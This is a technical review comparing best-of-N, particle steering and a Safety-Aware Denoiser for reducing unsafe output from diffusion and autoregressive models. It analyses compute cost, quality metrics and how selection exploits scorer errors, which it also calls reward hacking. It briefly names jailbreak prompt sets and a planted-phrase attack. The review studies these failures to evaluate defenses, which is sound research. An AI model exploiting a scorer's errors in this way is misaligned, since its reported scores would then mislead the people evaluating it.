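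The model can also be used to check whether a large advantage at equal N would remain at equal time. In the search for toxic text described earlier, best-of-N would have needed roughly 160 to 250 draws to match eight particles, so steering was faster as long as each particle took less than about 20 to 30 times as long as an independent draw. Each particle needed 1,000 generator steps and about 200 scores, one for each of four possible completions in 50 rounds. Steering would lose its speed advantage only if one score took as long as 100 generator steps or more.

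Counting forward passes also understates the compute steering needs when it uses the scorer's gradient to guide each step, because the gradient requires a backward pass through the scorer and usually the generator too. Gradient guidance raised the time to generate one image with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 2.4 to 20 seconds without adding any denoising steps. Steering with four particles and no gradients took 8.1 seconds and scored higher on ImageReward than gradient guidance did (0.898 compared with 0.668). Combining the two raised the score to 1.290 but took 55 seconds.

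### What the model leaves out

#### Batching

A GPU can process several candidates together in a batch, so four candidates often take less than four times as long as one. Singhal and colleagues' timings show both this saving and the extra time that steering takes. All the runs used Nvidia A100 GPUs, and the steering runs had five rounds of scoring.

| Generator | One image | Four independent images | Four particles | Four particles, two GPUs |
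|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | 2.4 s | 7.3 s | 8.1 s | 5.0 s |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 4.6 s | 15.6 s | 17.4 s | 9.1 s |
| SDXL | 11.5 s | 42.3 s | 43.5 s | 21.7 s |

With the smallest generator, four independent images took 3.0 times as long to generate as one, and with SDXL they took 3.7 times as long. Batching probably saved less time with SDXL because generating a single image already uses most of the GPU's capacity.

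Steering took 11% to 12% longer than independent generation with the smaller models and 3% longer with SDXL. Best-of-4 and four-particle steering therefore took almost the same time in these tests, so the earlier image results are a reasonably fair comparison.

Autoregressive language models usually gain more from batching. To produce each token, the GPU has to read all of the model's weights from memory, and it can use the same read for many texts. Up to a point, generating four answers in a batch may take little longer than generating one. Beyond that point, the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and each additional answer adds more time.

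#### Shared prompts and caches

All the candidates answer the same prompt, so an autoregressive model can process it once and reuse the stored results, called a cache, for each answer. Suppose a prompt takes one second to process and each answer takes two seconds to write. If the work is done one step after another, four separate requests take 12 seconds, while four answers that share a prompt cache take nine. Lew and colleagues store texts in a tree, which extends this saving to any opening that particles share after resampling.

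Most text diffusion models cannot reuse results so simply. Each position can affect every other position, so filling in one blank changes the network's internal results for the whole text. A cache from an earlier step is therefore only approximate.

A scorer can also waste time by rereading the text from the beginning at each check. With 50 evenly spaced checks, it reads about 25 times as many tokens as it would in one check of the finished text. An autoregressive scorer with its own cache can avoid most of this rereading by processing only the new tokens.

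#### Waiting for the slowest particle

Steering can't resample until it has scores for all the particles. Suppose each of four particles writes ten sentences on its own GPU, and each sentence takes either one or three seconds, with equal probability. Best-of-4 waits only for the slowest complete answer, which takes about 23 seconds on average. If steering compares the particles after every sentence, each round takes three seconds unless all four sentences take one second, so the average total is about 29 seconds, excluding scoring.

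Diffusion models avoid most of this delay because every particle takes the same number of steps, but the particles still have to wait for the scorer. In best-of-N, a scorer on a second GPU can work on one batch while the generator starts the next.

#### Memory

Best-of-N needs little more memory than a single output requires if it generates one output at a time and keeps only the best so far. Steering has to keep the state of every particle. For example, if a language model stores 128 kilobytes of cache per token, a 4,000-token text takes about half a gigabyte, and 64 particles of that length take more than 30 gigabytes unless they share a long opening. The scorer also needs memory if it runs on the same device.

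When the particles do not all fit in GPU memory at once, the sampler has to process them in smaller groups, which reduces the benefit of batching. It can also move their states to CPU memory and back, but the number of function evaluations (NFE) does not include the time this takes.

#### Early stopping

If 42% of outputs are unsafe and the filter is perfect, first-pass sampling needs 1.7 draws on average, which take 3.6 seconds at the speeds in the example above. Best-of-4 takes 8.4 seconds on every prompt. Steering can't save time in the same way because it rarely has a finished output to accept before the end. Steering could stop early if all the particles looked safe, but the rest of the text would then need to be safe without it.

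Reports of latency should include the slowest requests as well as the average, because an average can hide long waits for some users. For example, first-pass sampling takes 21 seconds on a prompt that needs ten draws.

#### Load on the server

The cost of drawing answers in parallel also depends on how busy the hardware is. Suppose a GPU can generate 32 answers at once with little loss of speed. If only one person is using it, best-of-4 uses spare capacity, and the user waits barely longer than for a single answer. If the server is full, the same GPU can serve 32 people with one draw each or eight people with best-of-4, so each best-of-4 request uses four times as much of the GPU's capacity.

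First-pass sampling suits a full server because it uses 1.7 draws per request in the example above instead of four. On an idle server, drawing four answers at once may be faster. Steering occupies four places at any load, and those places go unused during scoring unless the server can fill the gaps with other requests. A latency test on an idle machine is therefore a poor measure of the cost of running any of these methods for many users.

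### When equal time reverses the ranking

*Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) tested whether measuring cost by NFE or by elapsed time changes which method wins. It used three image generators: Wan2.1 with 1.3 billion parameters, Wan2.1 with 14 billion, and FLUX.1-dev. The benchmarks were GenEval, GenAI-Bench and UniGenBench, which all test how well images follow their prompts. Each method had up to 300 seconds per prompt on Nvidia H200 GPUs, including the time for generation, scoring and moving data.

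The baselines were best-of-N, breadth-first search, depth-first search and zeroth-order search. Breadth-first search is the closest to particle steering. It ran groups of eight particles, scored them during generation, and resampled them according to each particle's best score so far, as with the max potential. Depth-first search goes back several steps when a draft scores badly, and zeroth-order search looks for better starting noise. The tests did not include Feynman-Kac steering, and none of them measured safety.

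On the smallest generator, breadth-first search did slightly better than best-of-N on all three benchmarks at around 4,000 function evaluations (NFE). Best-of-N did better when both methods ran for the same amount of time. Breadth-first search took much longer to reach 4,000 evaluations because of its frequent scoring, which the NFE count leaves out, so it explored fewer images in the same time.

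To summarize performance over the 300-second budget, Rawal and colleagues plotted the benchmark score against time and divided the area under the curve by the total time. This gives the average score over the budget.

| Benchmark | Generator | Zeroth-order | Depth-first | Breadth-first | Best-of-N | Flash-BoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | Wan2.1 1.3B | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
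| GenAI-Bench | Wan2.1 14B | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| GenAI-Bench | FLUX.1-dev | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| GenEval | Wan2.1 1.3B | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| GenEval | Wan2.1 14B | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| GenEval | FLUX.1-dev | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| UniGenBench | Wan2.1 1.3B | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| UniGenBench | Wan2.1 14B | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
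| UniGenBench | FLUX.1-dev | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Plain best-of-N had a higher average score than all three search methods in all nine settings, and beat breadth-first search by 0.11 to 0.17. This average favors methods that produce good images early, so a method that improves late could have a low average and still end with the best images. That did not happen on GenAI-Bench with the two larger generators, where the search methods hardly improved over time.

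Frequent scoring took so much time partly because the scorer had to write one or two sentences of reasoning before giving each verdict and score. The scorer was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. A safety classifier that produces its score in a single pass would take much less time, but a safety judge that reasons before answering would be similarly slow.

Two other features of the tests limit how far the result applies. Each setup used one GPU for generation and another for scoring, so the times measure latency, not total GPU use. FLUX.1-dev is a flow-matching model, so the search methods needed added noise to make copies diverge. Best-of-N did not need this noise, which can lower image quality.

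#### Cheaper drafts

Flash-BoN makes best-of-N faster by generating rough drafts, choosing one, and finishing only that draft at full quality. It combines three shortcuts: stopping slightly early, skipping some of the network's layers, and predicting some internal results from earlier steps instead of calculating them. An automatic search sets these shortcuts once for each generator and takes about three hours.

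NFE would also be misleading here, because drafts from the smaller Wan2.1 model still go through 49 denoising steps, but most of those steps take a shortcut and use much less compute than a normal one. On GenAI-Bench, Flash-BoN needed 90 seconds with this model to match the score that best-of-N reached in 300 seconds, and about 160 seconds with FLUX.1-dev. Choosing the shortcuts at random did worse than ordinary best-of-N because the drafts were too poor for the scorer to rank.

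Rawal and colleagues also used the layer-skipping and prediction shortcuts to speed up breadth-first search, but this raised its average score only from 0.49 to 0.55. The small gain fits the simple cost model, in which a faster generator doesn't reduce the time spent on intermediate scoring. Another reason they suggest is that the search stays close to the drafts it already has.

A better scorer can also worsen results if it is too slow. In a test on 100 prompts, the 72-billion-parameter version of the Qwen scorer gave worse overall results than the 7-billion-parameter version because it was slower and left time for fewer candidates. The 3-billion-parameter version was the fastest but did worst, because it was too poor at distinguishing good images from bad ones.

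### When scoring is cheap

Gao and colleagues reached a different conclusion about NFE. They studied autoregressive image generators, which build an image from a sequence of tokens. In most such models, each token describes one small patch, so an unfinished sequence shows only the top of the image. In models with ordered tokens, the first tokens describe the whole image roughly and later ones add detail. This makes unfinished images easier to score and suits a version of beam search that keeps the highest-scoring partial sequences.

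The number of function evaluations (NFE) counts each generated token and each scorer call as one evaluation. Best-of-N generates N sequences of T tokens and scores each once, so it takes N·T + N evaluations. Beam search that keeps k sequences and scores M extensions of each at S points takes k·T + S·k·M. With T = 256, k = 5, M = 10 and S = 9, beam search takes 1,730 evaluations, while best-of-50 takes 12,850.

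On an Nvidia GH200, scoring one image took 28 milliseconds with CLIP, 59 with ImageReward, and 181 with a method that detects individual objects. Scoring took a negligible share of total time in every test, and Gao and colleagues conclude that it is fair to count each scorer call as one evaluation.

The scorer was fast, but it needs an image as input, and decoding a partial sequence into an image was slow. The decoder was itself a generative model that needed several steps. As the number of scoring points rose, decoding came to take up most of beam search's running time, while the time spent generating tokens stayed roughly constant. In the simple cost model, v includes decoding as well as the scorer, so each round of scoring was slow. The NFE formula leaves out decoding, so a faster decoder would save much of that time without changing the NFE.

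Text does not need this kind of decoding, but if the sampler has to write possible endings before it can score an unfinished answer, v should also include the time spent writing them.

*VFScale* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-N with tree search on maze puzzles, using a diffusion model whose own network supplies the scores. The tree search tries several next steps, estimates the value of one by quickly completing a draft from it, and spends more effort on promising branches. A hybrid method starts as best-of-N and switches to tree search in the later steps, when the drafts are less noisy.

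All the methods used the same number of function evaluations (NFE), but their running times differed. With budgets of 11, 21 and 41 samples, the hybrid took 15% to 17% longer than best-of-N, and with 81 samples it took 31% longer. Pure tree search took about 2.5 to 2.7 times as long as best-of-N at the three smaller budgets. Zhang and colleagues attribute the delay to the fact that each step of tree search depends on the result of the previous one, while best-of-N can run all its draws in parallel. The timings are approximate, since even with a budget of one sample, where the methods had identical success rates, the reported times ranged from 1.0 to 2.2 seconds.

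The hybrid still outperformed best-of-N after accounting for its extra time. With a budget of 41 samples, the hybrid solved 80% of the largest mazes in 12.7 seconds per maze, while best-of-N solved 69% in 11.0 seconds. Best-of-N solved only 70% even with 161 samples.

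## How is output quality measured after filtering or steering?

A method can lower the unsafe rate by making the text worse. For example, an empty reply or a string of random words is harmless. Papers therefore report quality measures alongside the unsafe rate. Most of these measures are automatic, and text can get worse while any one of them improves.

### Perplexity

The usual measure of fluency is perplexity under a fixed language model, often GPT-2. For a text with tokens y₁, …, y_L it is

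perplexity = exp( −(1/L) · Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) )

where the sum covers all L tokens. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to a choice among 50 equally likely tokens at each position.

Repetition lowers perplexity, because a phrase is easy to predict once it has appeared. Suppose each token of a ten-token phrase has a probability of 1/50, so the phrase has a perplexity of 50. If the text then repeats the phrase four more times, and each repeated token has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of the whole text is 2.4. Stock phrases are also predictable, so a method that replaces detailed answers with standard refusals can appear to make the text more fluent.

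In fluency experiments by Singhal and colleagues, perplexity diverged from other measures of quality. When GPT-2 guided four particles, the diffusion model SSD-LM produced text with a perplexity of 11.0, compared with 14.1 for GPT-2 Medium, an autoregressive model of the same size. But the grammar classifier rated the steered text lower (80.0 compared with 87.6), and the steered text was more repetitive. On MDLM, best-of-4 with the three-word-sequence scorer cut perplexity from 85.3 to 52.1, while the grammar rating rose only from 28.9 to 30.1.

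Perplexities from different kinds of model are not comparable. For the diffusion model LLaDA, Yusuf and colleagues hide one token at a time and measure how well the model predicts it from the tokens on both sides. This is much easier than predicting the next token, so the values are around 2, while ordinary perplexity for MDLM's text is around 50.

### BERTScore

BERTScore measures how closely an output resembles a reference text, such as the original continuation of a web page. An encoder turns each token into a vector that depends on its context. Precision, P, is the average similarity between each output token and the most similar token in the reference. Recall, R, is the same average with the two texts swapped. The score is 2PR/(P + R).

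The measure suits translation, where good outputs tend to resemble the reference. An open-ended prompt has many good continuations, most of which look nothing like the reference. Texts with similar wording can also differ in meaning. "This mixture is safe to inhale" and "this mixture is not safe to inhale" differ by one word, so each would probably score well against the other.

Yusuf and colleagues use BERTScore on harmless prompts to check that their method leaves ordinary output alone, so the best result is no change from the unmodified generator. In their test on memorized text, making the intervention 64 times stronger lowered BERTScore only from 0.515 to 0.511. Quality may have held up, or the measure may be too coarse to detect the damage. Scoring deliberately damaged text would help show which. BERTScore on harmless prompts also doesn't measure the text a method produces on harmful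 ones, where it intervenes most.

### Diversity

The simplest measure of diversity is distinct n-grams, the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number of sequences. It detects repetition, but nonsense can score well. MDLM's unsteered text had a slightly higher share of distinct words (57% vs. 54%) and word pairs (91% vs. 89%) than GPT-2 Medium's, although its perplexity and grammar rating were far worse. When Singhal and colleagues used a toxicity classifier's gradient to guide SSD-LM, distinct pairs rose from 83% to 89% while perplexity worsened from 23.2 to 40.3. Longer texts also tend to score lower because they have more chances to reuse common words.

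A drop in distinct n-grams does not show that particles have collapsed into copies. With GPT-2 as the scorer, the share of distinct three-word sequences in SSD-LM's output fell from 92% to 86% with both four-particle steering and best-of-8. Best-of-N does not copy samples, so its drop must have come from selecting predictable text.

The Vendi score measures variety across a set of outputs. It starts from a table of similarities between every pair, scales the table's eigenvalues λᵢ to add up to one, and calculates

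Vendi score = exp( −Σ λᵢ · log λᵢ )

The score ranges from 1, when all n outputs are identical, to n, when they are completely different. Two pairs of identical outputs, with nothing in common between the pairs, score 2. Rawal and colleagues calculated the score for all the images each method generated in 300 seconds and found a correlation of 0.75 with final quality. Part of that correlation may arise because the faster methods generated more images, which raises the maximum score.

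### Refusals and helpfulness

Researchers often count refusals by searching for set phrases. Yusuf and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "not allowed to". This method would count "Minors are not allowed to buy alcohol" as a refusal and miss "Let's talk about something else." A reply can also contain a refusal and still be harmful. One of the paper's examples first declines to help, then explains how to encourage violence.

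Harmful and harmless prompts need separate refusal rates, because refusing is usually right only for the harmful ones. The average refusal rate on harmless prompts can still hide frequent refusals of one kind of prompt. If 5% of harmless prompts superficially resemble harmful requests, such as questions about medicine doses, and a method refuses half of those, that average rises by only 2.5 percentage points.

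A model that rarely refuses can still give unhelpful answers. To measure helpfulness, people or a judge model have to compare its answers to harmless requests with the original model's answers. BERTScore is a poor substitute for this comparison. Yusuf and colleagues calculated it for base models, which continue a text instead of responding to a request, so their scores don't show whether the chat versions became less helpful.

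### How selection exploits a scorer's errors

An output can get a high score because it is good or because the scorer overrates it. Choosing the highest-scoring output favors both, so its score tends to be too high. If quality and scoring error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, best-of-N improves quality by only half as much as it raises the score.

Rare, large scorer errors are more dangerous. Suppose 1% of a generator's outputs have a serious fault, such as dangerous advice in a reassuring tone, but the scorer gives them 1.0 and the rest about 0.5. Best-of-8 returns a faulty output 8% of the time, best-of-64 47% of the time, and best-of-256 92% of the time. Quality may improve at small N, because selection removes the worst ordinary outputs, and then fall sharply as N grows. Researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking.

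#### Early measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effect with a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. Smaller proxy models learned from the gold model's labels and then guided the selection, and the gold model scored the results. For best-of-N, the gain in gold score followed the curve

gain = d · (α − β · d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines, even as the proxy's score keeps rising.

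Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold score and to reach overoptimization. Larger generators gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at about the same divergence as smaller ones. In the reinforcement learning runs, a penalty on divergence raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score.

Best-of-N's KL divergence from the base model is at most 1.2 nats for N = 8 and only 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. Safety baselines that draw four or eight samples therefore apply fairly weak selection, and with a good scorer, they may reduce output quality very little. A result at N = 8 is weak evidence about quality at N = 1,000.

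In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) also account for the data used to train the scorer. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They derived an upper limit on performance from information theory and proved that a suitable procedure can reach it. The resulting law fitted their experiments with an R² of 97% to 99% for both best-of-N and tilting. This supports treating the scorer's training data as part of the method, since two baselines with the same N can behave differently if one scorer was trained on far more comparisons.

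#### Remedies

One remedy is to stop ranking outputs once they are good enough. In the example with the 1% fault, if ordinary outputs also pass the filter, first-pass sampling returns a faulty output 1% of the time, regardless of the limit on draws. The floor set by the filter's errors remains, but further selection no longer makes the problem worse.

A weaker tilt also reduces faulty outputs. The tilted distribution would return a faulty output 11% of the time with λ = 5 and 60% of the time with λ = 10, however many samples were used to approximate it. The strength of the tilt therefore needs to be checked against real quality, even when the sampler reproduces the tilted distribution perfectly.

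If a system does select the highest score, it can raise its threshold with N, as Rho and Lee do. *A Contextual Quality Reward Model for Reliable and Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Rho, 2025) explains why this is necessary on hard prompts. If the number of acceptable candidates in a batch is fixed, adding an unacceptable one either leaves the winner unchanged or replaces it with an unacceptable text that scored higher, so it can never correct a mistaken acceptance. More draws eventually add acceptable candidates too, but on hard prompts these are too rare to help at moderate N.

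The thresholds are only as reliable as the hard prompts used to calculate them. Rho identified these by drawing 150 responses to each candidate prompt and checking whether fewer than 5% were acceptable. Acceptability was based on the reward model's scores, so the test could miss a hard prompt if those scores were far too high.

#### Particle steering

Particle steering can apply much stronger selection than best-of-N with the same number of candidates, because it selects repeatedly. In the earlier ten-sentence example, eight particles found a one-in-1,024 outcome 96% of the time. That requires a divergence of at least 6.5 nats, over five times the limit for best-of-8. If a scorer overrates some feature, each round of resampling can make that feature more common. With the max potential, a draft that was overrated once also keeps its high score in later rounds, even if the scorer stops overrating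 it.

Direct evidence on particle steering is limited. The 2022 study measured best-of-N and reinforcement learning. The tilting experiments of Aouad and colleagues are more relevant, since particle steering is meant to sample from a tilted distribution, but a small set of particles may approximate that distribution poorly.

In the toxicity search by Singhal and colleagues, the held-out classifier labeled nearly three times as many best-of-8 texts from MDLM toxic as the steering classifier did. Under the strongest steering, it labeled a fifth fewer than the steering classifier. One would expect this pattern if the search increasingly found texts that only the steering classifier labeled toxic. The pattern is not proof of this, because the two classifiers were trained on different data and may define toxicity differently.

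Selecting among the generator's own samples seems safer than following the scorer's gradient. On SSD-LM, eight particles and gradient guidance produced similar rates of toxic text according to the steering classifier (25.0% and 22.3%), but a held-out classifier found more with particles (29.7% compared with 22.6%). Perplexity stayed near the original 23.2 with particles (23.9) and rose to 40.3 with gradient guidance.

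### Why the scorer should not be the judge

Selecting outputs by a score raises their average score even if the score is meaningless. If a scorer gave each output a random number between 0 and 1, the average would be 0.5 for a single draw and 0.89 for best-of-8, with no change in quality. Using the same filter to judge the outputs it accepted is even more misleading. In the earlier example of an imperfect filter, 7% of the accepted answers were unsafe, but the measured unsafe rate would be 0% because the filter had already accepted them all.

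Rawal and colleagues tested the effect on images by running Flash-BoN with different scorers and judging each result with ImageReward, HPSv3 and VQAScore. ImageReward and HPSv3 are models of human preferences. VQAScore is the probability that a vision model answers "yes" when asked whether the image matches its description. Gains over a single image were largest when the scorer and judge were the same, at 270% for ImageReward, 40% for HPSv3 and 26% for VQAScore.

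The 270% gain looks large partly because ImageReward's average score started at only 0.331, and zero has no special meaning on its scale because scores can be negative. But the effect is also clear in ImageReward's own units. Its average rose by about 0.89 when ImageReward was used to select the images, compared with 0.32 for HPSv3 and 0.26 for VQAScore, so most of the gain disappeared when a different model was used for selection.

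When ImageReward was the scorer, the average score rose to about 1.22 within the first batch of eight images and then stayed flat for the rest of the 300 seconds. Rawal and colleagues suggest that its scores had come to reflect a narrow preference and could no longer distinguish between candidates. The selected images tended towards one aesthetic style, whatever the prompt. General-purpose vision-language models were better scorers, improving results on all three judges by 6% to 14%, although none matched the gain a judge showed when it was also used to select the images.

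Using a different judge to measure quality is not enough if it makes the same mistakes as the one used for filtering or steering. The two versions of GPT-2 in the fluency experiments may share mistakes, as may safety classifiers trained on similar data.

### Why an unsafe rate needs a refusal rate

The Safety-Aware Denoiser steers each step of a text diffusion model away from a collection of known unsafe texts. Yusuf and colleagues tested it on LLaDA-Instruct, a chat model, with prompts from WildJailbreak, a set of requests designed to get around a model's safety training. One judge was a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, which checks whether a reply carries out the harmful request. These are the results for the plain prompts, without any attack designed for diffusion models:

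| Replies | Unmodified | With the denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, by set phrases | 87.4% | 6.6% |
| Harmful, by the HarmBench judge | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| Neither | at least 8.0% | at least 89.2% |

The unsafe rate changed by only 0.4 points, yet the model's behavior changed on about four prompts in five. The new replies might be useful and harmless answers, evasions, refusals in unusual words, or nonsense. The 0.4-point change is also too small to mean much, especially as the paper reports whichever settings gave the lowest rate. Choosing settings this way favors those where the judge mistakes unsafe replies for safe ones, just as best-of-N favors replies that the scorer overrates.

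Llama Guard, the second judge, flagged more replies as unsafe when the denoiser was used. With DiffuGuard, a defense that finds and rewrites harmful passages in a draft, the unsafe rate was 1.0% without the denoiser and 4.6% with it. Yusuf and colleagues think the most likely cause is a change in style, because the denoiser replaces flat refusals with replies that discuss the topic. They cite research in which changes of style alone made Llama Guard flag more harmless text. They say they cannot rule out a real loss of safety without human labels.

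A rise in the judge's measured unsafe rate can mean that more replies are unsafe or that the judge wrongly flags more safe ones. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 0.1% of safe ones. If 1% of replies are truly unsafe, the measured rate is 1.0%. If the new style makes the judge wrongly flag 3.7% of safe replies, the measured rate rises to 4.6%, although the replies are no more harmful than before. The measured rate would also be 4.6% if the judge's accuracy stayed the same and the true unsafe rate rose to 5%. People would have to label a sample of replies from both versions to tell these cases apart.

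On AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, LLaDA-Instruct's refusals fell from 99.6% to 3.5%, while the HarmBench judge reported 0.0% harmful replies both times. These rates give no evidence that the model found a harmless and useful answer to nearly every request.

Judges also miss harmful replies. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt asks for a campaign against hiring disabled people. With the denoiser, the model wrote about challenging stereotypes but kept the aim of increasing the "inclusion of able-bodied candidates". Llama Guard labeled the reply safe, but Yusuf and colleagues disagree. Llama Guard also passed two replies that other defenses gave to the same prompt, one the single word "assistant" and the other a jumble of broken phrases. Neither was harmful, but a defense that achieved a low unsafe rate through such replies would be useless to a user.

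The denoiser's results are more convincing on PAD, an attack that plants fixed phrases such as "Step 1:" in the draft and has the model fill the gaps. LLaDA-Instruct refused only about 1% of these prompts with or without the denoiser, so a change in refusals can't explain the improvement. With DiffuGuard also running, the rate of harmful replies on WildJailbreak fell by 16.2 points according to the HarmBench judge, but only 6.0 according to Llama Guard.

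## What did the direct comparison on a text diffusion model find?

Yusuf and colleagues compared their Safety-Aware Denoiser with both baselines on MDLM, the masked diffusion model from the toxicity search described earlier. The denoiser produced about as few unsafe texts as steering with eight particles, in one twenty-ninth of the time. That speed difference is too large to be chance, but the test used only 100 prompts, too few to show that any of the methods was safer than the unmodified model. Best-of-8 also did far worse than eight independent draws should, and the paper doesn't include the details that would explain why.

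### How the Safety-Aware Denoiser works

The method adapts the safe denoiser, which Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced for images in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*. A denoiser is the network in a diffusion model that predicts the finished output at each step.

Imagine splitting the model's training data into a large safe part and a small unsafe part. The model's prediction is then a weighted average of two others, one based only on the safe data and one based only on the unsafe data. If π is the probability that a draft belongs to the unsafe part,

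model = (1 − π) · safe + π · unsafe

Solving for the safe prediction gives

safe = model + β · (model − unsafe), where β = π / (1 − π)

Suppose π is 0.2, so β is 0.25. If the model gives a slur a 30% chance at some position and the unsafe prediction gives it 70%, the safe prediction gives it 0.30 + 0.25 × (0.30 − 0.70), or 20%. In theory, a sampler that used the exact safe prediction at every step would draw from the safe conditional distribution, which is the distribution of texts in the safe part of the data.

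Nobody can calculate β exactly, because that would require comparing each draft with nearly all of the training data at every step. Yusuf and colleagues instead estimate what they need from a reference set of unsafe texts. Each corrected step works like this:

1. Score how well the draft matches each reference text, position by position.
2. Turn the scores into weights and average the reference texts at each position. This is the unsafe prediction.
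3. Average the match scores to get an estimate of β, and multiply it by a constant, η, that sets the strength.
4. Move the model's probabilities away from the unsafe prediction.

Simple subtraction could produce negative probabilities once the quantities are only estimates, so the last step uses a ratio. If p is the model's probability for a word, u is the unsafe prediction's, and b is the strength from step 3, the new probability is proportional to

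p · (p / u)^b

With b = 0.25 and only two possible words, the slur in the example falls to 22% instead of 20%.

Other approximations matter more. In the exact theory, a reference text gets no weight if it differs from the draft by even one word. Because the model writes the draft itself, every reference text would lose its weight within a few steps, so the practical version penalises mismatches instead. It also averages the reference texts one position at a time, so it cannot represent how their words combine.

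The estimate of β is also weak because it considers only how much a draft resembles unsafe text. The exact β is the odds that the draft is unsafe, which also depend on how much it resembles safe text. The estimate is close to its maximum of 1 on a completely blank draft and shrinks as the model fills in words that don't match the references, so the correction is strongest before the model has written anything. Yusuf and colleagues say that η needs retuning for each model and reference set, and that the method does not certify safety.

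### Why the correction stops early

In the comparison with the baselines, the correction was active for only the first 125 of 1,000 steps. The reasoning is that early steps settle the general direction of a text, including whether it will be harmful, while later steps fill in the details. Earlier work on images also found that this kind of guidance lowers quality unless it fades.

The paper's own tests mostly support correcting early. Correcting roughly the first quarter of the steps worked best. Longer windows lowered quality without making the text safer, and windows that began later had little effect. Shorter windows also slowed generation less. On LLaDA, correcting 64 of 256 steps reduced throughput by 18%, and correcting 192 reduced it by 37%. Increasing the reference set from 100 to 5,000 texts changed throughput by at most 2.3%.

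The pattern was different when the aim was to stop MDLM from reproducing memorised training text. At the strongest setting, correcting the first half of the steps reduced the overlap with the original from 18.6% to 16.9%. Correcting the first three quarters reduced it to 16.1%, and so did correcting only the second and third quarters. Acting early may help with the general direction of a text, but it seems to matter less for avoiding particular strings of words.

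Yusuf and colleagues likewise argue that best-of-N cannot fix a text that went wrong early in generation. That is true of any one draft, but best-of-8 has seven others, each with its own early steps, so the argument applies only to prompts where nearly every draft goes wrong.

### The results

MDLM continued 100 of the most toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of openings from web text with toxicity scores. The BERTScores come from separate harmless prompts, so the ideal is no change.

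| Method | Unsafe rate | Perplexity | BERTScore | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.42 | 49.0 | 0.555 | 15 minutes |
| Best-of-8 | 0.38 | 51.3 | 0.558 | 2.0 hours |
| Four particles | 0.39 | 43.5 | not reported | 4.4 hours |
| Eight particles | 0.32 | 42.6 | 0.573 | 8.7 hours |
| Safety-Aware Denoiser | 0.33 | 34.6 | 0.537 | 18 minutes |

The methods' BERTScores differ only slightly. The denoiser lowered the score by 0.018, and steering with eight particles raised it by the same amount. The denoiser scored 0.544 with the same settings in another of the paper's tests, so some of its drop is probably noise.

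Part of the denoiser's low perplexity may be a side effect of the formula. The correction raises the model's own probabilities to the power 1 + b, about 1.5 at the first step, before dividing by the unsafe prediction. Any power above 1 makes likely words even likelier, as a lower temperature does, and this tends to reduce perplexity whatever the reference texts contain. Running the same steps at a lower temperature, without reference texts, would show how much of the improvement this explains.

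#### How much 100 prompts can show

With 100 prompts, each unsafe rate has a 95% margin of error of 9 to 10 percentage points. The margin on the difference between two rates is about 13 points, and the largest drop from the unmodified model's rate was 10 points. An unpaired test therefore can't distinguish any of the methods from the unmodified model. For best-of-8, the data are compatible with anything from an 18-point drop in the unsafe rate to a 10-point rise.

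A paired analysis might be more informative, because every method continued the same prompts. Using eight particles reduced the number of unsafe texts from 42 to 32. If ten prompts changed from unsafe to safe and none changed the other way, the probability of a result at least this lopsided by chance would be about 0.2%. If 25 changed from unsafe to safe and 15 from safe to unsafe, it would be about 15%. The paper reports only the totals, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

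A larger test, which did not include the baselines, provides better evidence for the denoiser. On MDLM, the denoiser lowered the unsafe rate from 38.4% to 32.6% with a reference set drawn from RealToxicityPrompts. All the rates in that test are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 prompts. If so, the 5.8-point drop has a margin of error of 5.9 points and narrowly fails an unpaired significance test, while the drop on LLaDA, from 19.8% to 14.8%, passes.

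The reference texts and the test prompts came from the same collection, which could have given the denoiser an unfair advantage. The advantage can't have been large, because reference texts from two other collections, ToxiGen and BeaverTails, also lowered MDLM's rate, to 32.8% and 33.4%. A reduction of 5 or 6 points therefore seems a better estimate of the denoiser's effect than the 9 points in the smaller test.

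#### What the timings show

Best-of-8 took eight times as long as a single draw, to the precision of the table, so batching saved no measurable time. This suggests that the draws ran one after another or that a single draw already used the GPU's full capacity. Scoring the finished texts added too little time to show in the table.

Steering was much slower. Steering with four particles took as long as 17.6 ordinary runs, and with eight as long as 34.8, or about 4.4 runs per particle in both cases. An ordinary run took 9 seconds, so each particle took about 30 seconds longer. Steering adds no denoising steps, so most of the extra time must have been spent on scoring.

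Yusuf and colleagues say that steering selects among the drafts at each step. With 1,000 rounds of scoring, 30 seconds is 30 milliseconds per round, which is plausible for a small classifier. With 50 rounds, the number Singhal and colleagues used for text, it is 0.6 seconds per round, which would suggest a large classifier or several completions per draft.

The 29-fold difference in speed therefore depends heavily on how the baseline scored its drafts. With 50 rounds at 30 milliseconds each, eight particles would have taken about 2.3 hours instead of 8.7. The denoiser would still have been nearly eight times as fast, because it generates one text instead of eight.

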